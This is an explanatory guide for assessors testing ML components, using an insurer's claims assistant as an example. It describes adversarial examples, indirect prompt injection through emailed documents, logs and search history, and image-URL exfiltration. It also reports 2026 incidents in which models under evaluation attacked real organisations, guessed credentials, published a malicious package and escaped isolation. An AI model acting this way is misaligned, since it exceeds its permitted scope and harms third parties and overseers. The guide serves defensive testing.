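# What security assessors need to know about a machine-learning component: interfaces, data formats, seeds, prompts and environment

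## What is a security test of a machine-learning component, and why does it depend on documentation?

In machine learning (ML), a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a set of examples, so the program's behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that someone wrote. A security test of such a program looks for inputs that break a security property. The program might disclose what it should keep secret (confidentiality), give a wrong result that suits an attacker (integrity) or stop serving its users (availability). The person or team who runs the test, inside or outside the developer's organisation, is the assessor. Assessors rarely build what they test, so they depend on the developer to tell them what data the program receives, in which format, and what settings and instructions it runs with. If any of this information is wrong, they can end up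 testing a version of the program that nobody uses.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, divides security testing into techniques for generating test cases, oracles for judging them, and criteria for measuring progress and deciding when to stop.

### The component, its model and the system around it

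The test covers the ML component, which is a trained model together with the code that prepares its input and decodes its output. Smith, Martinez and colleagues define the component similarly, as a data-processing module and a trained model, in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The model alone is a large set of numbers and the arithmetic that applies them, so it cannot open an image file or an email. The larger system also includes databases, web forms, payment software and staff. An upstream interface is any path by which data or instructions reach the component, and a downstream interface is any path by which its output reaches software, people or the outside world.

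ETSI limits its report to the component. It says the connections between the component and the rest of the system also need testing, but it does not cover integration testing. Smith and colleagues assess the whole system, including the component.

An insurer might handle car claims with two machine-learning components. The first is an image classifier. A claimant uploads photographs of the damaged car, and preprocessing code resizes each one and scales its pixel values. The model then returns a score for each damage grade, and further code turns the scores into one grade for the claim file. The second is an assistant built on a large language model, which is a model trained to continue text. The assistant reads claimants' emails, retrieves passages of policy text and can request a payment by calling a tool, which is a function in the insurer's own software.

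The assistant's behaviour depends on several things that a claimant never sees. The system prompt holds the insurer's standing instructions, such as which payments need a person's approval. The chat template is the rule that joins those instructions, the emails and the replies into the single sequence the model reads, with special markers between them. Sampling settings, such as temperature, govern how the model picks each next token (a word or a piece of one). At a higher temperature, unlikely tokens come up more often. A seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator, so the same seed gives the same series of random draws.

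### Generating test cases

ETSI uses the term "test case" to mean input data that the assessor feeds to the component to expose a vulnerability. Some methods of making test cases come from ordinary software testing, such as fuzzing, which runs the program on many mutated inputs. For an image classifier, the mutation can be noise added to existing pictures. Other test cases, called adversarial examples, are specific to ML. An adversarial example is so close to a correctly handled input that the output should be the same, but it differs. Testers measure this closeness with a norm, such as L0 (the number of changed values), L2 (the straight-line distance) or L∞ (the largest change to any single value). For the insurer's classifier, an adversarial example would be a photograph of a scratched door, altered too slightly for a claims handler to notice, that the classifier grades as severe damage.

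ETSI sorts the techniques for finding adversarial examples by how much knowledge of the model they require. Full-knowledge techniques use the model's internals, mostly the gradient, which measures how much the output would shift for a small change in each input value. Zero-knowledge techniques use only the model's outputs. They estimate the gradient from many queries, search by trial and error, or train a substitute model on the target's outputs and attack the substitute. Attacking a substitute is useful because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others, even those with different architectures and training data.

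For the assistant, a test case is more likely to be an email with an instruction hidden in it, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. The assessor has to make sure that the hidden text reaches the assistant. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark for tool-using assistants and found that its software had dropped 39 of 43 attack texts before the assistant could read them. The software inserted a text only when a free-form "data source" field matched one of four fixed phrases. It still ran every scenario without raising an error and counted each one as an attack trial.

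### Deciding whether a case has passed

The test oracle is the mechanism that determines whether a test case passes or fails. In the simplest case, it compares the actual output with the expected output. A test case passes if it detects no vulnerability and fails if it finds one, so a failed test case means the attack succeeded.

The specification for ordinary software gives the expected output, but ETSI notes that nobody knows all the expected results for an ML component in advance. Testers call this the test oracle problem. The insurer, for example, has no list of correct grades for every photograph a claimant might upload. ETSI describes several substitutes. A metamorphic relation states how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way. For example, sin x must equal sin(x + 2π), whatever its value. Similarly, mirroring a photograph of a dented wing should not change the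 damage grade. Differential testing runs a second system with the same function and treats disagreement as a sign of error, though ETSI warns that the reference system can have faults too. A statistical oracle returns a probability instead of a verdict.

All of these depend on information the developer has. For example, if the insurer grades damage on the driver's side more severely, the mirroring relation does not hold, and an assessor who does not know this will record vulnerabilities that do not exist.

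Language models return free text, which is even harder to score, so researchers often design tests with an exact criterion for success. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) placed an invented secret in the system prompt and counted an attack as successful only when that exact string appeared in a response. This rule is unambiguous, but it would miss a secret that the model revealed in paraphrase.

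An oracle can be exact and still wrong. The benchmark that Shaw audited counted an attack as successful whenever the assistant called a tool on the attacker's list, however it used the tool, even though many legitimate tasks needed the same tools. Shaw re-scored the same recordings of 258 attack runs under a corrected rule that also checked each call's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. The attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%, entirely because of the change in scoring. The gap would differ elsewhere, because it depends on how often legitimate tasks and the attack use the same tool, and this is a preprint by one researcher about one benchmark. But the insurer's assistant has a very similar problem. Requesting payments is part of its job, so a payment request alone is not evidence of compromise. The assessor also needs to know which payee and amount the claim file would justify.

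### Deciding when to stop

Testers of ordinary software often stop when their tests have exercised enough of the code. Researchers have carried the idea over to neural networks, whose basic units are neurons, each producing a number called its activation. One measure in ETSI's report, k-multisection neuron coverage, takes the range of activations that each neuron showed on the training data, cuts the range into k equal sections, and computes

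coverage = (sections that at least one test input reaches) / (k × number of neurons).

With 1,000 neurons and k = 10, there are 10,000 sections, and a test set that reaches 6,000 of them has 60% coverage. ETSI advises against relying on coverage alone, citing research that found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness.

Its preferred stop criteria measure robustness more directly. A photograph x is robust within distance δ if every altered version x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ receives the same grade. The assessor fixes the required δ before testing. One successful attack within that distance shows that the component fails the criterion. Finding no such attack is much less conclusive, since the assessor has tried only some of the possible alterations, and ETSI concedes that extending the guarantee to every valid input can be computationally infeasible for large networks. δ is also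 ambiguous unless the assessor knows whether to measure it on the photograph as uploaded or on the resized and rescaled version that reaches the model.

For the assistant, the natural quantity to measure is a success rate over repeated attempts. *AI Red Teaming Methodology* (Ajayi, 2026), the in-house method of the security firm Hacken, has the assessor set the number of repetitions and the thresholds for success and failure in the test plan, then report the run count with each rate. Statistics determine how many attempts are enough. Shaw calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 60% to 35% requires 62 attack scenarios for each defence compared. The suite had 43, so Shaw does not treat the lack of a significant difference between defences on the strongest model as evidence that they had no effect.

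### Why documentation matters more than for ordinary software

An assessor can often reconstruct missing documentation for an ordinary program from the rules in its code, but a person cannot read rules off a neural network's weights in the same way. ETSI therefore concludes that security testing should cover the training data as well as the component, because the data shapes the component's behaviour. Smith and colleagues add that developers filter noise, normalise values and select features in the code around the model. These decisions determine what the component treats as important and what it discards, but an outsider can hardly derive them from the deployed system alone. In the first of the eight steps in their assessment procedure, the system's owner hands over all available information. In the third, the team gathers more, if possible by interviewing the developers. If the owner has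 not fully disclosed the component, the team also has to find it in the fourth step.

Variation in the output also makes testing harder. ETSI gives the example of self-learning systems, which keep changing in use, so the same input can produce different predictions at different times and a security property can weaken after the test. Sampling can also vary the output of a language model whose weights never change. An email containing injected instructions may fail on the first attempt and work on the tenth. If the assessor does not know the sampling settings, a lower attack success rate after a fix could be due to the fix, a changed temperature or chance.

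*Machine learning principles*, guidance from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests that developers treat the model as a component of the wider system and document its inputs, outputs and limits, such as uncertainties and value bounds. The advice is for system designers, but an assessor needs the same information and much more.

### What access the assessor has

Documentation is one of several things a developer can give an assessor. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from access to the model and calls it "outside-the-box access". A plainer name is contextual documentation.

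| Access | What the assessor gets | What it makes possible, after Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Test sets, manual attacks, attacks that need no gradient |
| Grey-box | Some internals as well, such as token probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | All internals: weights, activations, gradients | Gradient-based attacks, study of internal mechanisms, further training of the model |
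| Contextual documentation | Information on how the developer built and deployed the system | Review of code, data and method; better-aimed tests |

White-box access to a model does not include contextual documentation. An assessor could have every weight of the insurer's classifier and still not know how the upload form resizes a photograph. Conversely, a firm that rents a language model from a provider controls the system prompt and the tools but never sees the weights. Both Shaw and *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* assume a defender in that position. The firm cannot offer white-box access to the model, but it can immediately hand over its prompt, tool descriptions and settings.

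However, documents cannot replace the test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. It also argues that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the assessor queries the system as deployed, since a copy with a different prompt or filter may behave differently.

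Authors use "white-box" differently, so readers of test reports should also check which meaning applies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* uses the term to cover weights, source code and the training procedure, but typically not the training data. Ajayi uses it for source code, prompts, policies and configuration, much of which Casper and colleagues would classify as documentation.

### What the assessor knows and what the attacker knows

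The same colour terms also describe the attacker whom the assessor imitates. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the ML system and a black-box attack as one by an attacker with minimal or no knowledge of it. The review *Wild Patterns* (2017) represents perfect knowledge as (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the features, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters.

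An assessor's knowledge can differ from the simulated attacker's by as much as the test requires. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran language models and their defences on the researchers' own machines, but simulated an attacker who could only send queries and did not know which defence was in place. The paper justifies this choice by arguing that a defence has no excuse for failing against publicly available attacks. That is fair when the defence fails, but if it holds, the test shows little about how it would fare against an attacker who studies it first.

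*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, a convention that cryptographers trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. The paper tests 12 published defences with attacks fitted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Two of the defences rely on wording in the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. Standard benchmark attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the fitted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

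NCSC advises organisations to minimise what an adversary can learn, since reconnaissance is often the first stage of an attack. That advice concerns what an organisation publishes, so a developer worried about the risk of sharing so much detail can still share it with an assessor in confidence. The insurer can give the assessor its system prompt on those terms. The assessor can then run the injected emails twice, first as a claimant who has never seen the prompt and then as one who has obtained a copy.

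## What must the assessor know about the systems connected to the component?

An attacker reaches an ML component through the systems that feed it, and most of the damage appears in the systems that use its output. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, describes these systems as among the most critical things to document for penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

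For each interface, the assessor should record who can influence the data, which checks apply to it, which permissions and credentials (passwords and keys) come with it, and what happens when something fails.

The owner of a system does not always control its contents. A company owns its server logs, for example, but anyone who sends the server a request can influence what they contain. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes three vulnerabilities in Google's Gemini assistants. Two of them let an attacker plant instructions in places that few people would think of as inputs, namely the log entries that one assistant read and the search history that another feature used for personalisation. Google patched all three after the researchers disclosed them, according to OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025).

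The assessor needs to know where each check runs and whether code enforces it. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software security non-profit, warns that injected instructions can override a control written only into the system prompt. A check that runs only in the user's browser is also weak, because an attacker can send the request without the browser.

The assessor needs to know the component's permissions, because they often exceed those of its users. In one of nccdavid's scenarios, a language model compares financial records and can read several customers' data at once, although the ordinary user interface would show each customer only their own. A customer who can steer the model can read the others' records. nccdavid recommends limiting the model to the current user's permissions and treating every internal service it can call as though it were open to the public.

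Failures can also reveal information. nccdavid describes a service that labels jokes "funny" or "unfunny" and returns a server error if the model answers anything else. Users never see the model's text, but an attacker can ask the model yes-or-no questions about its hidden prompt and read the answers from the labels. An assessor who knows about the labels and the error can test for this leak directly.

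### Upstream interfaces

User input is the most obvious upstream interface. The assessor should record whether users must log in, which browser checks the server repeats, and what the component receives when a check rejects a message.

Uploaded files first go through a parser, such as a PDF reader or text-recognition software, which an attacker can also target. The record should cover the accepted file types, the parser's own permissions, and whether it extracts text that a person viewing the page would not see. It should also state whether an unreadable file goes to a staff member or is dropped without notice.

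Anyone who can change what a sensor detects controls part of the component's data. nccdavid cites altered road signs that led self-driving vehicles to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Useful details include who can get near the sensor, which device credentials it uses, whether the software compares its readings with another source, and whether the component keeps using the last reading after the signal drops out.

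Many language-model systems search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. For these systems, the assessor needs to know who can add or edit documents, whose permissions govern the search, and how soon a deleted document is removed from the index and any caches. OWASP counts the search as a failure if it returns a passage the user is not allowed to see, even if the model does not use it.

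A tool result is text or data returned by a service the model has called. A trustworthy service may still return content written by strangers, as a web search does. Memory, the notes a system keeps between sessions, can carry an injected instruction from one conversation into the next. For both tool results and memory, the assessor should find out who can write the content, which account reads it, how it is filtered, and whether error messages also reach the model as text.

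A third-party model is an upstream interface when its output feeds the component. Its provider controls the model and can replace it, so the record should name the provider, the data it receives, the access key, any filters, and the fallback if the service is unavailable.

### Downstream interfaces

If a parser reads the component's output, the assessor should know which program it is, how strictly it validates the output, which account it runs under, and whether it rejects malformed output or tries to repair it. If the component writes to a database, the assessor should know which tables the component's account can change, whether the database checks the values, and whether staff can undo a bad entry.

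If a web page displays the output, the assessor needs to know whether the page shows it as plain text or renders its formatting, whether the page loads images from other sites, and whose logged-in session it runs in. For a tool call, the record should list the available functions, the limits on their arguments, and the identity they run under. It should also cover what happens after a timeout, because an automatic retry could send a payment twice.

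Human reviewers are another downstream interface. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary of an email depends on the model for the evidence needed to overrule it. The assessor should record what the reviewer sees and can approve, and whether a case waits or goes ahead if the reviewer does not respond. OWASP suggests testing whether false urgency or a long run of approval requests makes a reviewer miss a problem they would normally catch.

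If another model reads the component's output, the assessor needs to know whether that model can treat the output as instructions and which tools it can use. An attacker who cannot do harm through the first model may still use it to pass instructions to a second model that has harmful capabilities.

### Trust boundaries and the interface table

A data-flow diagram shows these connections on one page, with arrows for the data that moves between outside parties, programs and data stores. A trust boundary crosses an arrow wherever data passes between parts of the system that different people control or that have different permissions. At each boundary, the receiving side should check the data instead of relying on the sender.

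For the insurer's claims assistant, part of the diagram might look like this, with # marking a trust boundary:

```
claimant    ==#==>  mailbox       -->  text extractor  ==#==>  assistant
policy team ----->  policy index  ------------------------->  assistant
assistant   ==#==>  payment service  ==#==>  bank
assistant   ==#==>  claim page in a handler's browser
```

nccdavid recommends a boundary between the insurer's own assistant and payment service, though a developer might not draw one there in an ordinary application, because anyone whose text reaches a language model may be able to influence what it does. The model should therefore count as a potential attacker, and the services behind it should validate its output like any other untrusted data.

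The diagram shows where data goes, but has no room for checks and credentials. The interface table adds them. The insurer's might read as follows:

| Interface | Who can influence the data | Checks | Permissions and credentials | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email text (upstream) | Anyone who knows the claims address | Spam filter | Sender needs none | Email waits in a queue |
| Attached document (upstream) | Claimant, or a garage that wrote the estimate | Virus scan, but nothing on the extracted text | Extractor can read the whole mailbox | Assistant receives the email without the attachment |
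| Policy passages (upstream) | Policy team | An editor approves changes | Search account can read every customer's policy | Assistant answers without them |
| Claim record, as a tool result (upstream) | Claimant, staff and the photo classifier | Data types only | Assistant can read every open claim | Error text goes to the assistant |
| Notes from earlier emails (upstream) | Assistant, and through it the claimant | None | Separate notes for each claim | Assistant starts without notes |
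| Rented language model (upstream) | Model provider | Provider's content filter | Insurer's access key; provider receives the email text | A second provider takes over |
| Payment tool (downstream) | Assistant picks payee and amount | Service confirms that the claim exists; the €1,000 approval limit is only in the system prompt | Can pay any account up to €10,000 | Service retries after a timeout |
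| Claim page (downstream) | Assistant writes the summary | None; page displays formatting and images | Runs in the handler's logged-in browser | Page shows the summary as plain text |
| Reply email (downstream) | Assistant | None | Can write to any address | Undelivered email returns to the mailbox |
| Human approver (downstream) | Assistant writes the summary | Approver can open the original email | Can release payments above €1,000 | Payment waits |

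Some gaps are visible before testing. The insurer intends a person to approve payments above €1,000, but the payment service will accept up to €10,000 without approval. OWASP recommends testing such checks without the language model, by sending requests directly to the service. If the service accepts a test request for €5,000, the approval limit depends entirely on the model following its instructions. The policy search needs a similar test under different customers' identities, because its account can read every customer's policy.

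### An instruction hidden in an emailed document

The table shows that outsiders can write the attached documents and that nothing checks the extracted text. The assessor could test this by emailing the insurer a repair estimate containing an instruction that a person would not notice, such as one to pay a dummy account that the assessor set up.

OWASP advises putting the test text into a document, processing the document through the actual pipeline, and confirming that the text reaches the model before checking whether the model acts on it. The assessor can then determine separately whether the extractor passed on the hidden text, whether the assistant requested the payment, and whether the payment service accepted the request. If the extractor dropped the text, as the benchmark software in Shaw's audit did, the attempt did not test the assistant's resistance.

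If the assistant requests the payment and the service refuses it, the assistant is vulnerable but an attacker can't get the money this way. According to the table, the assistant can also read every open claim and send email to any address, so an attacker could use the same hidden text to request another customer's details. The assessor would test this with invented customer records and their own mailbox.

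Researchers have demonstrated such attacks. The Hacker News reports that the security firm Varonis built a test agent on the OpenClaw platform and gave it a mailbox of synthetic business data. One plain email got the agent to forward mock access keys and a fake customer export to an outside address. Another firm, Imperva, got an agent to follow instructions that the user never saw, which were placed inside shared contacts and location pins. These demonstrations do not establish how often such attacks succeed, but they show that an inventory listing only chat messages is incomplete.

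The remedies also differ. A software update fixed Imperva's flaw. For the weakness that Varonis found, The Hacker News recommends limiting what the agent can do on its own. For the insurer, that would mean changing the permissions column of its table.

### Output that another program runs or displays

The claim page displays formatting and images from the assistant's summary. To display an image, the browser contacts the server where it is stored, and the image's address can carry data to that server. nccdavid describes an attack on Google's Bard assistant that used this. Instructions in a malicious document made the model insert an image from an outside site, with the chat history appended to the image's address. The user's browser then sent the conversation to the attacker when it requested the image.

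For the insurer, the assessor can test whether the claim page is unsafe by giving it a prepared summary that refers to an image on the assessor's own server, then checking whether the handler's browser requests the image. This test gives the same result each time because it does not involve the language model. A second test, starting with an email, shows whether a claimant can make the assistant write such a summary.

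Other programs may execute part of the output. For example, if a reporting tool inserts the assistant's text directly into a database command, the database may execute some of that text. Punctuation can also cause errors. In nccdavid's example, an application produces comma-separated files, and an attacker gets the model to add a comma. If the fields in the insurer's payment file are claim number, payee and amount, the payee "Miller, Sons" would push "Sons" into the amount field. A strict parser would reject that line, but a lenient one might accept it, and the insurer could pay the wrong sum.

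### Why testing the component alone misses both

An assessor who tests only the component may miss either problem. Pasting the hidden instruction directly into the prompt bypasses the mailbox, the virus scan and the extractor. The attack may then succeed in the test although the real extractor would have removed the instruction, or fail because the assessor imitated the extracted text badly. On the output side, a component test shows a summary containing a web address. Whether that is dangerous depends on the page, which ETSI's component-level methods do not cover.

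OWASP makes the same point about retrieval systems. It attributes many of their failures to the pipeline and its configuration, such as permissions that do not carry over from the original documents, and says that prompt-only tests will miss these failures. It therefore recommends sending attacks to the system's own interface, with production filters on, and looking for their effects downstream. For the insurer, a record in the payment service is better evidence of an attempted payment than a sentence in the assistant's reply.

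Developers also build defences outside the model. In testimony to the United States Congress, Hansen (2025) said that protecting Google's models from indirect prompt injection takes model hardening, input and output checks, and system-level guardrails. A test of the model alone would examine only some of these defences.

An end-to-end test can miss weaknesses in individual components. If the payment service blocks every attack, the assessor may never learn that the assistant requested the payment each time, and a later change to the service would expose the weakness. Assessors can avoid this by testing each interface separately as well as the whole path. OWASP also recommends checking each control under normal conditions first, because the test results look the same whether an attack defeated the control or it never worked.

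### The test environment's connection to the outside world

An assessor usually works on a copy of the system, and that copy can also connect to other systems. If the insurer's test assistant still holds the live email credential, for example, a successful attack could email a real claimant's details to a stranger. The documentation therefore needs to list the outside systems the test environment can reach and the credentials it uses to reach them.

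In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google found that they had been wrong about this. All three disclosed that models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations by the same outside firm, Irregular. These evaluations included capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve secret information from a fictional target.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this both to a "misunderstanding" with its evaluation partner and to a misconfiguration that neither of them knew about. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

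In one of the three, the fictional target had the same name as a real organisation's web domain. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real one instead. In another, the model published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. An inventory of outward connections should therefore include both the machines the component can contact and the places where it can publish something for others to download.

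Meta gave its account on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for inadvertently giving a model internet access. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports Meta's statement that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems, and its promise of a "full retrospective". Meta did not explain in its statement which setting was wrong or what it had agreed with Irregular.

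Google confirmed three incidents on 18 September, about four months after they happened. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, as saying that the model had found public information online and guessed credentials for websites "it thought were part of the test". She said the model had stopped in all three cases. Irregular told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model should have been offline and that internet access was unintentionally available. Adkins's statement to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, adds only that Irregular has since changed its testing processes.

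Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post-mortem from August, also says internet access was unintentionally available. The firm had given the models a fictional company name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. It normally checks that such names do not belong to anyone, but missed a little-known domain. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario, so the accounts do not fully match.

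They also leave open what the parties had originally agreed. An unnamed source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and had different expectations of how the "typically internet-enabled evaluations" would run. If the source is right, checking the machines against a written specification might not have helped, because the parties may have had different specifications in mind. Irregular plans to document each exercise's set-up, assumptions and parameters with its customers, which fits the source's account.

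Accounts also differ on how the models got online. A letter on the Meta case from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) refers to "successful efforts by these models to gain unauthorized internet access". NPR (2026) reports that human error let Meta's model out and that it did not hack its way out of the sandbox, the isolated test environment. Anthropic likewise describes an open path to the internet, and contrasts it with the incident OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, in which models escaped isolation through a previously unknown software flaw. A check of the network settings could have found the open path, but probably not the unknown flaw.

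Ordinary trial runs would not be a reliable way to expose the open path, either. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 runs would have less than a 10% chance of producing even one incident. Trying to connect to an outside server from the test machine would be a much quicker check.

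Searching the records afterwards is harder than listing in advance which environments can reach the internet. Anthropic's September follow-up reports that the July review missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. A reliable list of environments with internet access would have given the July review a better starting point.

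### Isolation, scope and realism

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it believed the models had mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that view, saying it had relied too much on the models' statements about what they believed. It now attributes the models' behaviour partly to recklessness and biased reasoning about the evidence. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The developers and the evaluator have a stake in how others see these events. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four cases.

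Experiments in the follow-up help explain why a statement in the prompt cannot replace isolation. Anthropic restarted its models from points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. When it added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Clear limits in the prompt may therefore help with some models, but the network still has to block the connection.

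Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside evaluators who test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

- Run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, permitting a connection only to the model's own interface and keeping the access keys for that interface outside the environment.
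- Verify this configuration before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, since a model that cannot reach its target is more likely to look elsewhere.
- State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in the prompt, as instructions and not as descriptions of the environment.
- Monitor the model's actions and network traffic during the run, and stop it if it goes beyond its scope.

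Irregular adds that evaluators should recheck fictional names before each run, because someone may have registered a matching domain since the last one.

Irregular argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. But deliberately granting access also carries risks. In a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. The parties need to record whether they chose complete isolation or controlled access, which destinations are permitted, and who can stop the run.

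The insurer faces a smaller version of this choice. It can replace the bank, the payment service and the outgoing mail server with simulations, so that no test can move money or contact a claimant. The interface table should mark each connection as live, simulated or blocked, and list the checks that each simulation leaves out. If the simulated payment service accepts every request, the assessor can see that the assistant requested a fraudulent payment, but would have to test a faithful copy of the real service to find out whether that service would have paid.

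## Which input and output formats matter, and how does a wrong assumption distort a test?

An ML component often returns an answer even when its input is in the wrong format. For example, if the assessor swaps the red and blue channels in a photograph of a red car, an insurer's classifier will receive a blue car and still grade the damage without raising an error. The assessor therefore needs enough detail about each input's format to reproduce it exactly.

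| Data | Shape and data type | Range, order and units | Preparation | Limits and faulty input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Height, width, number of channels; whole numbers or decimals | 0–255 or 0–1; order of the colours; position of the channels in the array | Decoder, cropping, resizing method and library, normalisation | Largest upload; corrupt files; transparency |
| Tables | Number and order of columns; data type of each | Units, valid range and valid categories for each column | Scaling; how categories become numbers | Missing values; unknown categories |
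| Audio | Sampling rate, number of channels, bits per sample | Range of the signal | Decoder, resampling, noise removal | Longest recording; how the software splits long ones |
| Text | Character encoding | Permitted characters and languages | Clean-up of characters; tokeniser and its version | Length limit in tokens; which part the software cuts |

For images, "channel order" can mean the order of the colours or whether the channels come before or after height and width in the array. The OpenCV library loads colours in the order blue, green, red, while Pillow loads them as red, green, blue.

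The software that opens the file matters too, because libraries decode the same JPEG into slightly different pixel values. *SysNoise* (2023) tested more than 20 models with different software from that used in training. The differences, which included four image decoders, 11 resizing methods and lower numerical precision, reduced performance by up to 9.97% in image classification and 10.67% in object detection. An assessor who uses the wrong decoder could mistake the resulting errors for successful attacks.

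For tables, the main risk is testing a change that means nothing in the real world. Suppose the insurer also scores claims for fraud, using the car's age, its mileage and the amount claimed. Adding 0.1 to the mileage is a trivial change if the column is in kilometres, but a large one if the software has scaled it to 0–1. The assessor also needs each column's limits, or the attack may appear to succeed by using an impossible value, such as a car age of minus three years.

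The sampling rate of audio limits which sounds can reach the model. A recording with 16,000 samples a second can represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. If the component resamples its input to that rate, an attack sound above 8,000 hertz disappears, or turns into a lower sound if the resampler doesn't filter it out first. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, includes audio transformations among the preprocessing steps that can deliver hidden instructions to a model.

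Two strings can look the same to a person but be different inputs to the component. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have different character codes, so a word containing the wrong one may get past a filter and reach the model as different tokens. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022), a survey, describes how Boucher and colleagues studied commercial text systems from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and IBM and concluded that they needed thorough input sanitisation. An assessor should know which characters the software removes or replaces before the tokeniser runs.

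Length limits can also invalidate a test. If the insurer's software keeps only the first 4,000 tokens of an email, an instruction at the end of a longer email never reaches the assistant.

### Faulty input and unused input types

A claimant might leave the mileage blank. If the software fills the gap with the average mileage, leaving the field blank is an easy way to hide an unusual value. If the software doesn't fill it, the calculation may return "not a number" (NaN), a special value for undefined results. Any test of whether NaN is greater than a number comes out false, so a rule that sends claims with a fraud score above 0.8 to an investigator would let through a claim whose score is NaN. ETSI lists NaN among its test oracles.

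OWASP recommends submitting malformed and oversized documents through every available route, then checking whether they disrupt the service or exploit the parser. The assessor can find the developer's intended response in the last column of the interface table.

The documentation should also list input types that the model accepts but the product does not use. The insurer sends its assistant only text, but the rented language model might also accept images and audio. The assessor should find out whether the insurer's software blocks these types or just never sends them. If it doesn't block them, a later update that forwards scanned pages as images would expose the assistant to attacks that nobody has tested. Similarly, the upload form may ask for JPEG photographs while the library behind it opens a dozen other formats.

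### How normalisation can weaken an attack

For an image classifier, the assessor usually sets a budget, the largest change an attack may make to any pixel value. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.0314 when pixels are scaled to 0–1.

Many classifiers then normalise each pixel value x by subtracting a mean m and dividing by a standard deviation s:

z = (x − m) / s

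If an attack adds δ to x, the mean cancels out and z changes by δ/s, where s is the standard deviation. With s = 0.229, the full budget changes z by 0.0314 / 0.229, or about 0.137.

Suppose the assessor has the model but does not know about this step, and applies the 0.0314 to z. The original pixels then change by only 0.0314 × 0.229 ≈ 0.0072, or about 1.8/255. This change is roughly 4.4 times too small, so the classifier looks more robust than it is.

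The opposite mistake exaggerates the weakness. If the assessor applies 0.137 to pixels on the 0–1 scale, the attack can change each value by about 35/255, which a claims handler might well notice. A mistake about the scale can be even larger. If the component takes pixels from 0 to 255, a budget of 0.0314 is 255 times too small. Saving the attacked image in an ordinary 8-bit format would then erase the change, because the software rounds every pixel to a whole number.

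### What a testing tool asks for

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library for attacking and defending ML models, asks for these facts when an assessor connects a model to it. For a neural network that the assessor tests as a black box, the relevant parameters are:

| Parameter | What it describes | Example for the insurer's classifier | What a wrong value can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `input_shape` | Size of one input | 3 channels, 224 × 224 pixels | Stop the test, or attack an image of the wrong size |
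| `channels_first` | Position of the colour channels in the array | True | Make the tool treat rows of pixels as colours |
| `clip_values` | Smallest and largest permitted value | 0 and 1 | Permit impossible pixels, or forbid valid ones |
| `preprocessing` | Number to subtract, then number to divide by | m and 0.229 | Make the attack too weak or too strong |

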